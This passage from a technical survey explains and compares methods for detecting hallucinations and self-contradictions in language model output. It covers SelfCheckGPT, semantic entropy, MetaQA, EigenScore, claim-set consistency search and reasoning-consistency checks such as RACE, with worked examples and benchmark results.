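SelfCheckGPT starts with the response that a user would read. The tester samples more responses to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the first response with every sample. Each comparison gives a number from 0 (consistent) to 1 (inconsistent), and the sentence's score is the average:

S(i) = (1/N) · Σ xᵢₙ

Here N is the number of samples and xᵢₙ is the result of comparing sentence i with sample n.

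If the first response gives 1955 and the ten answers above are the samples, its score is 0.4, because four of the ten disagree with it. A response with the correct year, 1957, would score 0.9, because nine disagree. The score measures how unusual a statement is for that model, which is only indirect evidence about whether the statement is true. The average score, weighted by how often the model gives each year, is 0.54, which is the probability that two answers disagree.

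The five variants of SelfCheckGPT differ in how they compare the answers. To test them, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model, write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people. They generated each passage at temperature 0 and drew 20 samples at temperature 1 to compare with it. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences in the 238 passages and found major errors in 39.9 percent and minor errors in another 33.1 percent.

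| Method | How it compares a sentence with the samples | All non-factual sentences | Major errors, harder test | Whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | finds the most similar sentence in each sample | 82.0 | 46.0 | 58.2 |
| Question answering | writes multiple-choice questions and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers | 84.3 | 40.1 | 61.1 |
| n-gram (single words) | looks for the word that is rarest across the samples | 85.6 | 41.0 | 64.7 |
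| Entailment | has a small inference model estimate whether each sample contradicts the sentence | 92.5 | 45.2 | 74.1 |
| Prompt | asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence | 93.4 | 53.2 | 78.3 |
| GPT-3's least likely token | uses GPT-3's own probabilities, without samples | 87.5 | 35.9 | 57.8 |
| Random scores | | 73.0 | 29.7 | |

The first two columns of scores show the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a detector's precision across all levels of recall. Random scores reach 73.0 in the first column because 73 percent of the sentences contain an error. The second column shows a harder test, which leaves out passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely and counts only major errors in the rest. The prompt variant still leads there, but it scores only 53.2, compared with 93.4 in the first column. The last column gives the correlation, multiplied by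 100, between a passage's average score and its human rating.

The three simpler variants of SelfCheckGPT did worse than GPT-3's own token probabilities at finding non-factual sentences, but better on the harder test and on whole passages. Sampling alone therefore did not always improve detection, and the method of comparison mattered a great deal. However, every variant works without token probabilities, which commercial providers may not reveal.

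The prompt and entailment variants also measure slightly different things. If a sample is a short biography that leaves out Freeman's birth year, it does not support the statement that he was born in 1955, so the prompt variant counts it as inconsistent. The entailment variant compares only the inference model's scores for contradiction, z_c, and entailment, z_e:

P(contradiction) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_c) + exp(z_e))

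This formula ignores the neutral class. For a biography that omits the birth year, neutral would be the right verdict, but the formula still returns a number, which can depend on a small difference between two weak scores. A high score from either variant can therefore mean that the samples omit a fact, even if none of them contradicts it.

Twenty samples may be more than the test needs. With ChatGPT making the comparisons, the correlation for whole passages fell only from 78.3 to 76.5 when Manakul and colleagues used four samples. A reliable reference text helped more than extra samples, so sampling is most useful when no such text exists. When they compared each passage with the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article, the correlation rose to 85.9, and the score on the harder test rose from 53.2 to 65.3.

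### Semantic entropy

While SelfCheckGPT scores each statement, semantic entropy scores the question by how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues tested it on a larger scale in 2024.

The first step is to sample several answers. The second is to put answers with the same meaning into one group, which requires each answer to entail the other. The third is to calculate the entropy of the groups, where p is the share of answers in a group:

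−Σ p · ln p = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers gave the same year, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if each gave a different year.

Unlike ordinary entropy, semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. A model that always gives Freeman's birth year as 1955 can write "1955", "He was born in 1955" and "Freeman's birth year is 1955". Semantic entropy counts these as one answer, whereas an entropy calculated over the exact wording counts them as three and can be high even though the year never changes.

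To form the groups, a program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with one member of each existing group. An answer joins a group if it and that member entail each other, and starts a new group if it matches none. Ten answers with the same meaning require nine comparisons, while ten with different meanings require 45, and each comparison can involve two entailment checks. The checks take the question into account, since an answer like "Paris" is not a complete claim without a question about the capital of France. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for the checks after finding that its judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

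The calculation above uses the discrete version of semantic entropy, which counts the answers in each group. The full version adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to those answers, so a likely answer counts for more than an unlikely one. The discrete version performed about as well in the 2024 experiments, and it works on models that return only text.

Semantic entropy cannot pick out the correct answer. In the Freeman example, the correct year is in the smallest group, so a user who chose the most common answer would get the wrong one. High entropy also doesn't prove that two answers contradict each other, as the compatible dates for BSkyB's digital service showed.

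The main experiments covered five sets of questions: general trivia, questions about Wikipedia passages, real Google queries, biomedical questions and simple arithmetic word problems. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) and sampled ten answers per question.

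Averaged over the 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. A method called P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and measures the probability it assigns to one of them being true, reached 0.698. P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller on more capable models.

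*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) argues that the 2023 work introduced semantic entropy without proper theoretical grounding. It derives the measure from the standard theory of uncertainty in classification, where a model chooses from a fixed list of labels, and reports better results from generating answers that differ in meaning. This addresses ordinary sampling's tendency to miss unlikely answers. If a model gives a second answer only 5 percent of the time, ten random draws will miss it about 60 percent of the time.

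### Splitting long answers into claims

Semantic entropy works best on answers that state one fact. Two biographies of Freeman might agree on his employer but disagree on his birth year, so it makes little sense to ask whether they mean the same thing. SelfCheckGPT has a milder form of this problem because it scores whole sentences, which Manakul and colleagues acknowledge can mix true and false information. The descriptions in the 2023 study by Mündler and colleagues averaged 1.6 fact triples per sentence.

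Regenerating each sentence from the preceding text does not solve this. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the new sentence may describe the person's family where the old one described a profession. The entropy then reflects uncertainty about what to mention next, even if the model would get every fact right. Mündler and colleagues had earlier run into the same problem when they asked ChatGPT just to continue a description.

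Farquhar and colleagues therefore break a biography into separate claims and have a model write questions that each claim could answer. For the claim that Freeman was born in 1955, one question would be "When was Freeman born?" The original model answers each question three times without seeing the biography's answer. Each question's score is the entropy of these three answers and the original claim, and the claim's score is the average over its questions.

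If two of the new answers gave 1955 and one gave 1960, the four answers would form groups of three and one, with an entropy of 0.56. Four answers allow only five possible values, from 0 when all agree to 1.39 when all differ, so a single question gives a very coarse score. Averaging over several questions gives a finer one.

They tested this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Semantic entropy separated true claims from false ones better than either asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True) adapted to long texts. P(True) did slightly better only after they discarded the most doubtful fifth of the answers. The test is small, and claims from the same biography are not independent, so the results support the procedure but do not establish how accurate it would be on other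 kinds of writing.

### Changing the wording instead of repeating the question

Sampling again does not help much if the model gives nearly the same answer every time. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal question that ChatGPT answered falsely. Most of the repeated answers were similar, so SelfCheckGPT gave the false answer a suspicion score of only 0.1.

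Their alternative, MetaQA, changes the wording of the answer. The model first gives a short answer, such as "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan". It then writes several statements with the same meaning and several with the opposite meaning, such as "Baseball is not the most popular sport in Japan". In separate requests, the model answers yes, no or not sure when asked whether each statement is true. If it accepts the original answer, it should also accept the paraphrases and reject the negations. Each violation raises the suspicion score, which is an average over all the statements. For the legal question, the model confirmed none of the reworded statements, and the score was 1.0.

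The term "metamorphic relation" comes from software testing. A tester may not know a program's correct output for an input, but may know how the output should change when the input changes. For example, negating a statement should reverse its truth value, whatever that value is. MetaQA questions the model about a statement instead of asking for the statement again, so it depends on the model's ability to judge claims as well as on its consistency.

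Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mistral-7B, using three question sets. MetaQA's F1 was higher on all four models, by 0.154 to 0.368, and most of the gain came from better recall. With Mistral-7B, the average F1 was 0.435 for MetaQA and 0.205 for SelfCheckGPT.

An F1 of 0.435 is still low. Mistral-7B got 51 percent of the questions wrong in HotpotQA, one of the three sets, so a program that flagged every answer would have had an F1 of about 0.68 there. The two scores are not directly comparable because MetaQA's is an average over all three sets, but doubling such a low score is weaker evidence than it sounds.

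Researchers can also reword the question. Farquhar and colleagues suggest this as an extension of semantic entropy, because a confident model should give the same answer to two versions of a question. The versions must be equivalent, though. "When was Freeman born?" and "What year was Freeman born in?" invite answers of different precision, which a strict test of equivalence would put in different groups.

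### Reading the model's internal states

While a model generates an answer, each of its layers represents the text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses these vectors to calculate EigenScore, a measure of how much sampled answers differ. This avoids the need for a separate model to compare the answers' meanings.

They sample ten answers and take one vector for each, from the last token in a middle layer. A covariance matrix then records how closely every pair of vectors is related. Its eigenvalues, which they label λ, show how much the answers vary along different directions. EigenScore is the average of their logarithms:

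E = (1/K) · Σ ln λₖ

K is the number of answers. Chen and colleagues add 0.001 to each eigenvalue, because the logarithm of zero does not exist.

The Freeman example shows how this works under a strong simplification. Suppose answers with the same year have identical vectors, answers with different years have perpendicular ones, and every vector has length one after centring. The groups of 6, 3 and 1 then produce eigenvalues of 6, 3 and 1 and seven zeros, which gives an EigenScore of −4.55. The score would be −5.99 if all ten answers gave the same year and almost exactly 0 if all ten gave different years.

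In this simplified case, EigenScore depends mostly on the number of groups. Changing the group sizes to 8, 1 and 1 lowers EigenScore only slightly, to −4.63, but lowers semantic entropy from 0.90 to 0.64. Real vectors also vary with wording, and two wrong answers can have similar vectors, so EigenScore measures how much answers differ without sorting them into groups.

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on three open models with between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. They compared it with a measure of overlapping words, and EigenScore's AUROC was up to 5.6 percentage points higher on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and up to 8.9 points higher on SQuAD, which asks about Wikipedia passages. On TriviaQA, where most answers have only one or two words, perplexity did best. Perplexity uses the average probability of the tokens in a single answer, so it required much less computation.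 Their main comparison did not include semantic entropy.

EigenScore still needs ten answers, and it works only on models whose internal vectors are accessible. It cuts off extreme values in those vectors to make overconfident, repeated answers less likely, but errors that a model repeats consistently remain a problem for any test based on agreement.

Other detectors avoid sampling by using the model's internal states. Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, train a classifier to recognise a false answer from the vectors, token probabilities or attention patterns that accompany it. Attention determines how much each earlier token affects the next one.

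During training, the model also gives a yes or no judgement of whether its own answer is right, and a second classifier estimates whether that judgement is right. The two classifiers can correct each other because their tasks are logically connected. If the judgement is yes, it and the answer are either both right or both wrong, whereas if it is no, exactly one of them is right. After training, the detector needs only the first classifier and one answer.

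A classifier trained on a model's internal states takes little compute to run, but it needs correctly labelled training data and can perform worse on kinds of questions that the data doesn't cover. Farquhar and colleagues found that their classifier did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no training on labelled answers.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

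In May 2026, *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on four small open models. Each model answered 50 questions from each of three datasets, for a total of 600 answers. The sampling methods drew five further answers per question.

| Method | AUROC over all 600 answers | Scores reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 0.688 | no |
| Agreement between samples | 0.638 | no |
| Natural language inference | 0.584 | no |
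| Semantic entropy | 0.527 | yes |
| Language model as judge | 0.510 | yes |
| Retrieval followed by inference | 0.454 | yes |

In self-evaluation, the model rates its confidence in each of its claims. Cherif recommends this method by default, but it is uncertain whether it outperforms simple agreement. Agreement did better on two of the three datasets and also came first when Cherif averaged over model-dataset combinations, with 0.686 against 0.627. A statistical comparison found no significant difference between the two. The computation they require is also hard to compare, because *HalluScan* assigns five model calls to self-evaluation even though the method's definition requires the model to rate only one answer.

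Combining the datasets is a more serious problem because their error rates differ so much. The models were wrong on 93 percent of questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, 74 percent in Natural Questions, which consists of Google queries, and only 2.5 percent in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A program that only recognised which dataset a question came from would have had an AUROC of about 0.91, far above every detector in the table. The overall scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a method finds wrong answers within one kind of task.

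The separate results are more informative, but some are based on very few cases. Agreement between samples scored 0.932 on ARC-Challenge, where only five of the 200 answers were wrong. On Natural Questions, which had a better mix of right and wrong answers, it scored 0.64 and self-evaluation scored 0.555.

Semantic entropy did much worse than it had in 2024. Correct answers tended to have higher entropy than wrong ones, so Cherif reversed the scores, but the AUROC was still only 0.527. A user without labels would not know to reverse the scores. Reversal also made retrieval worse. Its AUROC was 0.454, and would have been 0.546 in the original direction.

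Cherif attributes the result to small models repeating common misconceptions when they are wrong and phrasing correct answers in more varied ways. Varied phrasing should not raise semantic entropy if the grouping works, so errors in the grouping may have contributed. The experiment also used smaller models than the earlier one (1.5 to 3 billion parameters instead of 7 to 70 billion), a lower temperature (0.7 instead of 1) and fewer answers per calculation (five instead of ten). The result is a good reason to test semantic entropy on a new model before relying on it, but it does not show that the method fails on larger models.

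Mi and colleagues ranked the methods differently from Cherif. For one of their models, SelfCheckGPT had an average macro-F1 of about 70 percent on four datasets, compared with 61 percent when the model judged its own answer directly. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. SelfCheckGPT's lead was large on trivia and Google queries but only 2.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Its overall accuracy on MMLU was slightly lower than that of direct judgement. Their four models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, which may explain part of the disagreement with *HalluScan*.

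These results do not support one best detector. For short factual answers, semantic entropy has the strongest evidence on models of at least 7 billion parameters, but it requires generating about ten answers and running checks to group them. For longer biographies, SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant was the most accurate of its five variants, while its entailment variant came close with much less computation. A trained classifier can work with a single answer if its users have access to the model's internal states and enough labelled examples. Agnimo and colleagues' uneven results are another reason to test several methods on the intended task.

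Cherif also tried to reduce computation by sending answers that looked safe to a lightweight inference model and sampling only for the others. The estimated AUROC was 0.634, with about three model calls per question instead of five. This estimate is probably too high, because the program that decided which answers looked safe was trained on the full results of the same benchmark.

### Two sentences or many samples

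Mündler and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed SelfCheckGPT, but they compared it only with the unigram, BERTScore and question-answering variants. They did not test the later entailment and prompt variants, which were the two best at finding non-factual sentences in Manakul and colleagues' experiments.

The comparison tested the methods on two tasks. The first was to recognise contradictory pairs of sentences, which SelfCheckGPT was not designed to do. The second was to recognise non-factual sentences with the help of 20 alternatives. For the second, Mündler and colleagues changed their own prompt so that ChatGPT received the alternatives and gave a score from 0 to 10, which is close to what SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant does. The result suggests that a language model compares statements better than the three older techniques do, but it cannot show that two sentences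 are as informative as twenty.

The two-sentence test has the advantage of directing the generator to one particular fact, which a newly sampled biography may leave out. A contradiction also identifies the detail that needs checking and guarantees that at least one of the statements is false. An entropy of 0.90 gives no such guarantee, and users have to decide how high a score must be to justify a warning. But scores let users rank many statements and check the most doubtful first, or have the model decline to answer when its samples disagree too much.

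Mündler and colleagues also set the temperature to 0 when ChatGPT wrote the second sentence. In the Freeman example, that sentence would nearly always give 1955, provided the change of prompt didn't alter the probability of each year. The test would then find a contradiction only when the original description gave 1960 or 1957, which happens 40 percent of the time. If both sentences were sampled at random, they would disagree 54 percent of the time. Asking for more second sentences at temperature 0 would hardly help, because the model would keep giving the same year.

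The two-sentence test also does not always use fewer tokens than comparing many samples. The passages in the SelfCheckGPT experiments had about eight sentences and 185 tokens. Generating 20 more passages uses about 20 times as many tokens as the original. The prompt variant then compares each of the eight sentences with each of the 20 samples, so it processes a whole sample 160 times. The total is about 180 times the length of the original passage, excluding the instructions, or about 36 times with four samples. In the 2023 study, detection with the two-sentence test used 79 times as many tokens as the original text.

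SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant uses the large model only to generate the 20 samples and a small inference model to do the comparing. It may therefore cost less than the two-sentence test, although the sampled passages are output tokens, which cost more than input tokens.

A tester could also combine the two approaches by directing the model to one fact, as the gap-filling prompt does, and sampling several answers at a temperature above 0. If the ten answers about Freeman came from such a prompt, they would show both the conflict between 1955 and 1960 and how much more often the model gave one year than the other. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure for biographies is similar but uses a question instead of a gap.

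## Contradictions within an answer, a conversation or a chain of reasoning

In the 2023 test from *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, the generator writes both sentences for the same place in a text, so it is clear which two statements the judge should compare. In a long report or conversation, the conflicting statements can be thousands of words apart, and nothing marks them as a pair. Readers also see both statements, whereas the test's second sentence is not shown to them.

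Contradictions within an answer can also have a different cause from contradictions between sampled answers. When a model contradicts an earlier part of its own answer, the earlier statement was in its input and it could have copied it, so the conflict may come from a failure to use that text, even if the model had learned the fact. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) groups coherence within one long answer and agreement between sampled answers as "intrinsic consistency", but a model can pass one test and fail the other. For example, ten sampled biographies of an obscure person can each be coherent but give ten different birth years.

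### Choosing which statements to compare

A text with n claims contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 40 claims give 780 pairs and 100 claims give 4,950. Checking every pair takes a lot of computation and can also produce many false alarms. The ChatGPT judge of 2023 wrongly flagged about 3.4 percent of consistent pairs. At that rate, it would raise about 26 false alarms in a text of 40 claims with no contradictions. The true number would probably be lower, because most pairs concern unrelated facts and are easy to dismiss, but even a few false alarms per page would make a checker tiresome to use.

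Most methods therefore draw up a shortlist. *LegalWiz* filters the sentence pairs in a legal document, then runs a small inference model on those that remain. That model passes a pair to a large language model if it labels the pair contradictory or if its confidence is 0.7 or lower. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has a model scan a story for one kind of fact at a time, such as its timeline, characters or setting, and compare only the passages it extracts. Both methods miss any contradiction that the shortlist leaves out.

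Some contradictions appear only when three or more claims are considered together. A biography might say that a scientist was born in 1957, that she joined a university at 35, and that she arrived there in 1998. Any two of these claims are compatible, but all three cannot be true. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a set of claims can be inconsistent even when every pair in it is consistent, and looks for conflicts by splitting the set instead of comparing claims in pairs.

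Their method first asks a language model whether all the claims are compatible. If not, it divides them into halves and asks about each half. If one half is inconsistent, it searches that half. If both halves are consistent, the conflict must involve claims from both, so the method includes one half in each question while it narrows down the other. It stops when removing any one of the remaining claims would resolve the conflict. Finding two conflicting claims among 40 this way takes at most a couple of dozen questions, instead of the 780 needed to check every pair, although each question contains more text.

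Splitting also helps a model locate a conflict it has detected. He et al. built sets of about 30 claims with planted contradictions and asked several models for the largest consistent subset. On claims from VitaminC, a dataset of slightly altered Wikipedia statements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept only 61.7 percent of the valid claims when answering in one step, but 95.7 percent with splitting. On FEVER, where the conflicts are often simpler, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better without splitting, with an F1 of 98.9 percent against 96.4 percent. Splitting is therefore most useful when the contradictions are subtle.

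### Long documents

A document contradicts itself if any two of its statements conflict, however far apart they are. *TVIR* (2026), which evaluates AI-written research reports, has its judge apply a strict version of this rule. The judge counts distinct contradictions and ignores whether the report is factually accurate. It also ignores conflicts that would disappear without the citations, and it accepts two names for one method unless they lead to incompatible statements about that method.

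Li and colleagues apply a looser rule to fiction. They gave 21 models and writing systems 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and used OpenAI's o4-mini to look for errors. In one example, a patient is Michael Johnson in a hospital record but Robert Wilson on his identity card. The table shows some of the results, for models that have since been superseded.

| Model | Average length in words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
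|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.541 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. GPT-4o did not follow the requested length, so its stories had far fewer earlier facts to contradict.

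The figures also include errors that are not self-contradictions. The categories cover shifts in tone and abandoned plot elements, and one example is a medical error, in which a doctor measures blood pressure with a stethoscope. In another, listed as a timeline error, a man goes to the cinema "yesterday" and later describes "last night's movie" and a crowded "evening show", but these statements are compatible as printed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker cannot distinguish an error from a deliberate surprise ending, so it could not tell whether the patient with two names was meant to be an impostor.

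On the other hand, the checker misses many real errors. On 200 stories with 1,000 planted inconsistencies, its precision was 88.4 percent and its recall 55.0 percent. If these rates hold for errors that models make unprompted, GPT-5 makes about 0.14 errors per story rather than the 0.09 that the checker found. Two professional novelists who read the same stories did much worse, with an F1 of 28.1 percent against the checker's 67.8. This fits older psychological research showing that readers easily overlook contradictions that are far apart.

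The distance between a contradiction and the fact it contradicts depends on the kind of fact. The average distance was 31 percent of the story's length for geographical contradictions, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story, but only 4.7 percent for changes in narrative perspective. A checker that compares neighbouring paragraphs could catch the changes in perspective but would miss most of the geographical contradictions.

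Errors increased roughly in proportion to length, although the correlation was much weaker for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.48) than for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (0.97). *ConWriter* (2026), which presents a system for keeping long stories consistent, also found that length usually raises the risk, but not for every model. The number of pairs of statements, however, grows with the square of the length, so doubling a text's length roughly halves the fraction of pairs that are contradictory. As texts get longer, a larger share of the alarms from a checker that compares every pair will therefore be false, unless the checker becomes more accurate.

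Token probabilities might help identify which passages to check. In two open Qwen models, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities was 12 and 19 percent higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole. Li and colleagues suggest checking passages where entropy rises. But contradictions tend to involve names, dates and places, which are hard to predict even when they are right. A comparison with correct passages about similar facts would show how much of the difference comes from the errors themselves.

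After a model reports that a document contradicts itself, someone still has to find the inconsistent sentences. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, point out that a model asked for the inconsistent sentence could always include it by listing the whole document. They used ContraDoc, a set of 891 documents, about half of which contain one inconsistent sentence each. The inconsistent documents average 38 sentences, so a complete list would include, on average, 37 sentences that should not be there.

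One procedure asks the model to list the inconsistent sentences in a document, deletes them, and repeats the request on the shortened document until the model finds no more. Deleting one side of a conflict removes the conflict, so the model can look for others. Because each round can only add sentences to the list, a final request asks the model to re-examine the list and keep at least one. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, this procedure located inconsistent sentences better than a single request did, but neither approach was clearly better at deciding whether a document was inconsistent.

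### Conversations and corrections

A model contradicts itself in a conversation when it makes a claim in one turn and an incompatible claim in a later turn without withdrawing the first. For example, a model might tell a user that William T. Freeman was born in 1957, then ten turns later calculate his age from a birth year of 1955 without mentioning the change. The user can't tell from the conversation which year to trust.

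If the user supplies a web page and the model replies that the date it gave earlier was wrong, it has withdrawn one of its two claims and the user knows which one to discard. Counting this open correction as an unresolved contradiction would penalise useful behaviour. The model still made a false statement at some point, so the case should be counted as a hallucination but not as a contradiction left in the final text.

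A model can also make a mistake when it openly corrects itself. A user who asks "Are you sure?" adds no information about Freeman, yet the model may apologise and replace the correct year with a wrong one. *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (Liu, Sanyal and colleagues, 2023) cites the FlipFlop experiment by Philippe Laban and others, which challenged models in this way and found that they often changed their answers quickly and that their performance dropped. Accuracy can fall only if models abandon more right answers than they gain.

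An experiment that challenges a model's answers is most informative if it reports right and wrong first answers separately. If a model abandons 40 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, it is reacting only to the challenge, and a reversal is no evidence about whether the first answer was true. If it abandons 5 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones, a reversal is a good sign that the first answer was false.

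To find silent reversals, a program can record each claim with its turn, its speaker and whether the model has withdrawn it, then compare each new claim with the model's earlier claims that still stand. The record should also include what the user said, so that the program doesn't mistake a change the user prompted for a contradiction. For example, if a user moves a trip from June to July, the model has to change the dates in its plan.

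### Reasoning that does not support the answer

Many models produce a chain of reasoning along with an answer. Liu and colleagues call the output self-contradictory if correct reasoning leads to a wrong answer, wrong reasoning leads to a correct answer, or two steps of the reasoning contradict each other. They used short sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The cleaner got mad at the farmer because she brought lots of dirt." When asked who "she" was, a model wrote that the farmer had brought the dirt but then answered that "she" was the cleaner.

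That example contains a contradiction, but much of what they count does not. In another case, a model correctly took "his" to refer to an attendant, giving as its reason that the word indicates a male person. This is a poor reason, since the other person in the sentence could also be male, but it does not contradict the answer. Even correct reasoning steps can be consistent with a wrong answer if they stop before establishing who the pronoun refers to.

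The table shows how often each model's output met this broad definition on 50 questions from each of three datasets. The first percentage is for prompts without worked examples and the second for prompts with six. The models gave their answers before their reasoning.

| Model | WinoBias | WinoGender | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 28 / 32 | 60 / 26 | 30 / 18 |
| Mistral 7B | 48 / 50 | 42 / 26 | 24 / 26 |
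| Claude 3 Opus | 10 / 10 | 12 / 2 | 6 / 4 |

These rates are now out of date, and with only 50 questions, a single answer changes them by two percentage points. They still show that accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of a model's reasoning. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 answered 86 percent of the WinoGender questions correctly, but its reasoning was self-contradictory in this broad sense on 60 percent of them.

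In a larger sample of 353 WinoBias questions that run against gender stereotypes, GPT-3.5 had 129 cases of self-contradiction (37 percent) and Mistral 7B had 163 (46 percent). Only about one of GPT-3.5's cases and about 34 of Mistral's involved steps that contradicted each other. Under the strict definition, which counts only those cases, the rates would fall to roughly 0.3 and 10 percent.

GPT-4 was not good at spotting such reasoning. On GPT-3.5's answers to these questions, it had an F1 of 25.3 percent when asked directly and 52.2 percent when asked about specific faults, such as assuming the conclusion. Four computer science students averaged 66.7 percent on a sample of 150. Later models are much better at recognising inconsistent sets of statements, as o4-mini's results on the invented maps showed, but the students' score suggests that the categories are hard to apply.

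*Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's reasoning to predict whether its final answer is false. In one example, three of four sampled answers mention New York City, so the answers look consistent, but the reasoning behind them differs and includes unsupported claims. The paper's method, RACE, produces one main response and samples five more. A small trained model then reduces each chain of reasoning to the steps needed for its answer, so that a guess the original model abandoned doesn't count as a contradiction.

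RACE adds up four scores. The table gives the AUROC of each score alone across five open reasoning models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The last two rows are for comparison.

| What the score measures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Contradictions between the main response's essential steps and the sampled reasoning | 0.75–0.80 |
| Spread of the sampled answers over different meanings | 0.74–0.78 |
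| How well the main reasoning predicts the sampled answers | 0.67–0.69 |
| Share of names in the full reasoning that the essential steps leave out | 0.51–0.57 |
| All four together | 0.78–0.81 |
| Contradictions in the full, unshortened reasoning | 0.58–0.66 |

Shortening the reasoning made the largest difference. Comparing the full chains did only moderately better than chance, while comparing the essential steps did about as well as comparing the answers. This may be partly because the essential steps often contain the answer, so comparing them partly means comparing answers. Still, the reasoning seems to help, since the full RACE score is about 0.03 to 0.04 higher than the answer score on the same models. In a test on 100 questions, RACE took 49 percent longer than producing a single answer, and most of the extra time went on sampling.

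*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* recommends RACE for answers that are right for the wrong reasons, such as a correct decision to refuse a loan that cites the wrong regulation. The published scores do not measure how well RACE detects such answers, because Wang and colleagues labelled each response by whether its final answer was correct. In their evaluation, a warning about the loan decision would count as a false alarm.

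Bhatt (2026), in *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, came to the opposite conclusion about reasoning. He had a model write several explanations of why a claim was true and measured how similar they were. On 200 examples, half of them hallucinations, the similarity did not help identify the false claims, and he concluded that a consistent explanation is not a reliable sign of truth.

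Much of the disagreement probably comes from when the reasoning happens. In RACE, each sampled response reasons independently to an answer, so the responses can diverge when the model doesn't know the fact. In Bhatt's experiment, the claim is fixed before the model explains it. A model asked several times why Freeman was born in 1955 can defend that year every time, and the explanations will agree because they share the same false premise. Bhatt himself offers this explanation.

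The two studies also measure agreement differently. Bhatt uses Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words in both. "He was born in 1955" and "He was born in 1960" share four of six words, so their similarity is 0.67, although they contradict each other. "He was born in 1955" and "Freeman's birth year is 1955" share one of nine, so their similarity is 0.11, although they agree. RACE uses an inference model to estimate the probability of a contradiction, which is much better suited to the test.

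Bhatt's result is therefore good evidence, at least on his small sample, against comparing the wording of explanations written after the answer, but we can infer little from it about independent reasoning that leads to an answer. Running RACE's comparison on both kinds of reasoning for the same questions would show whether the timing of the reasoning or the measure of agreement matters more.

### Answers that the model rejects

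A model can also contradict its own answer when asked to judge it. For example, it might give Freeman's birth year as 1955 and then reply "No" when asked whether that answer is correct. This conflict is more informative than one between two birth years, because an answer and its denial cannot both be wrong.

A "No" doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, because the model's judgement is often no more reliable than its answer. Mi and colleagues found that models' direct judgements of their own answers had an average macro-F1 of 47 to 69 percent, depending on the model. A model that approves nearly everything it writes will also produce few conflicts between its answers and its judgements, however many errors it makes.

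They therefore treat the judgement as another statement that may be false. One of the two classifiers described earlier estimates the probability p that the answer is false, and the other estimates the probability q that the judgement is false. If the judgement is "Yes", the answer and the judgement are either both true or both false, so p should equal q. If it is "No", exactly one of them is true, so p should equal 1 − q.

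Suppose the model says "No", and the classifiers return p = 0.8 and q = 0.6. The rule requires p to be 0.4, so the estimates are inconsistent, and training penalises the gap. It also adjusts the penalty according to which classifier was closer to the truth. If the answer really is false, the "No" was right. The answer classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.8, and the judgement classifier gave it only 0.4. The weights on their penalties are:

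answer classifier: ln(1 + 0.4/0.8) = 0.41

judgement classifier: ln(1 + 0.8/0.4) = 1.10

Training pushes the judgement classifier to change more because it was further from the truth. Over many examples, the answer classifier learns from the judgements.

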